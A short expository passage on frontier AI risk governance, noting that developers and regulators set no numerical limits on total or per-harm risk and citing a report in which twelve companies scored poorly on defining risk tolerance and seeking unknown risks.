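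No developer or regulator appears to set a numerical limit on total risk across different kinds of harm. Most would struggle to, because they haven't set clear limits for each kind either. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, all 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining their risk tolerance. Most also scored near zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks, so a new kind of harm could grow for some time before any limit applied to it.
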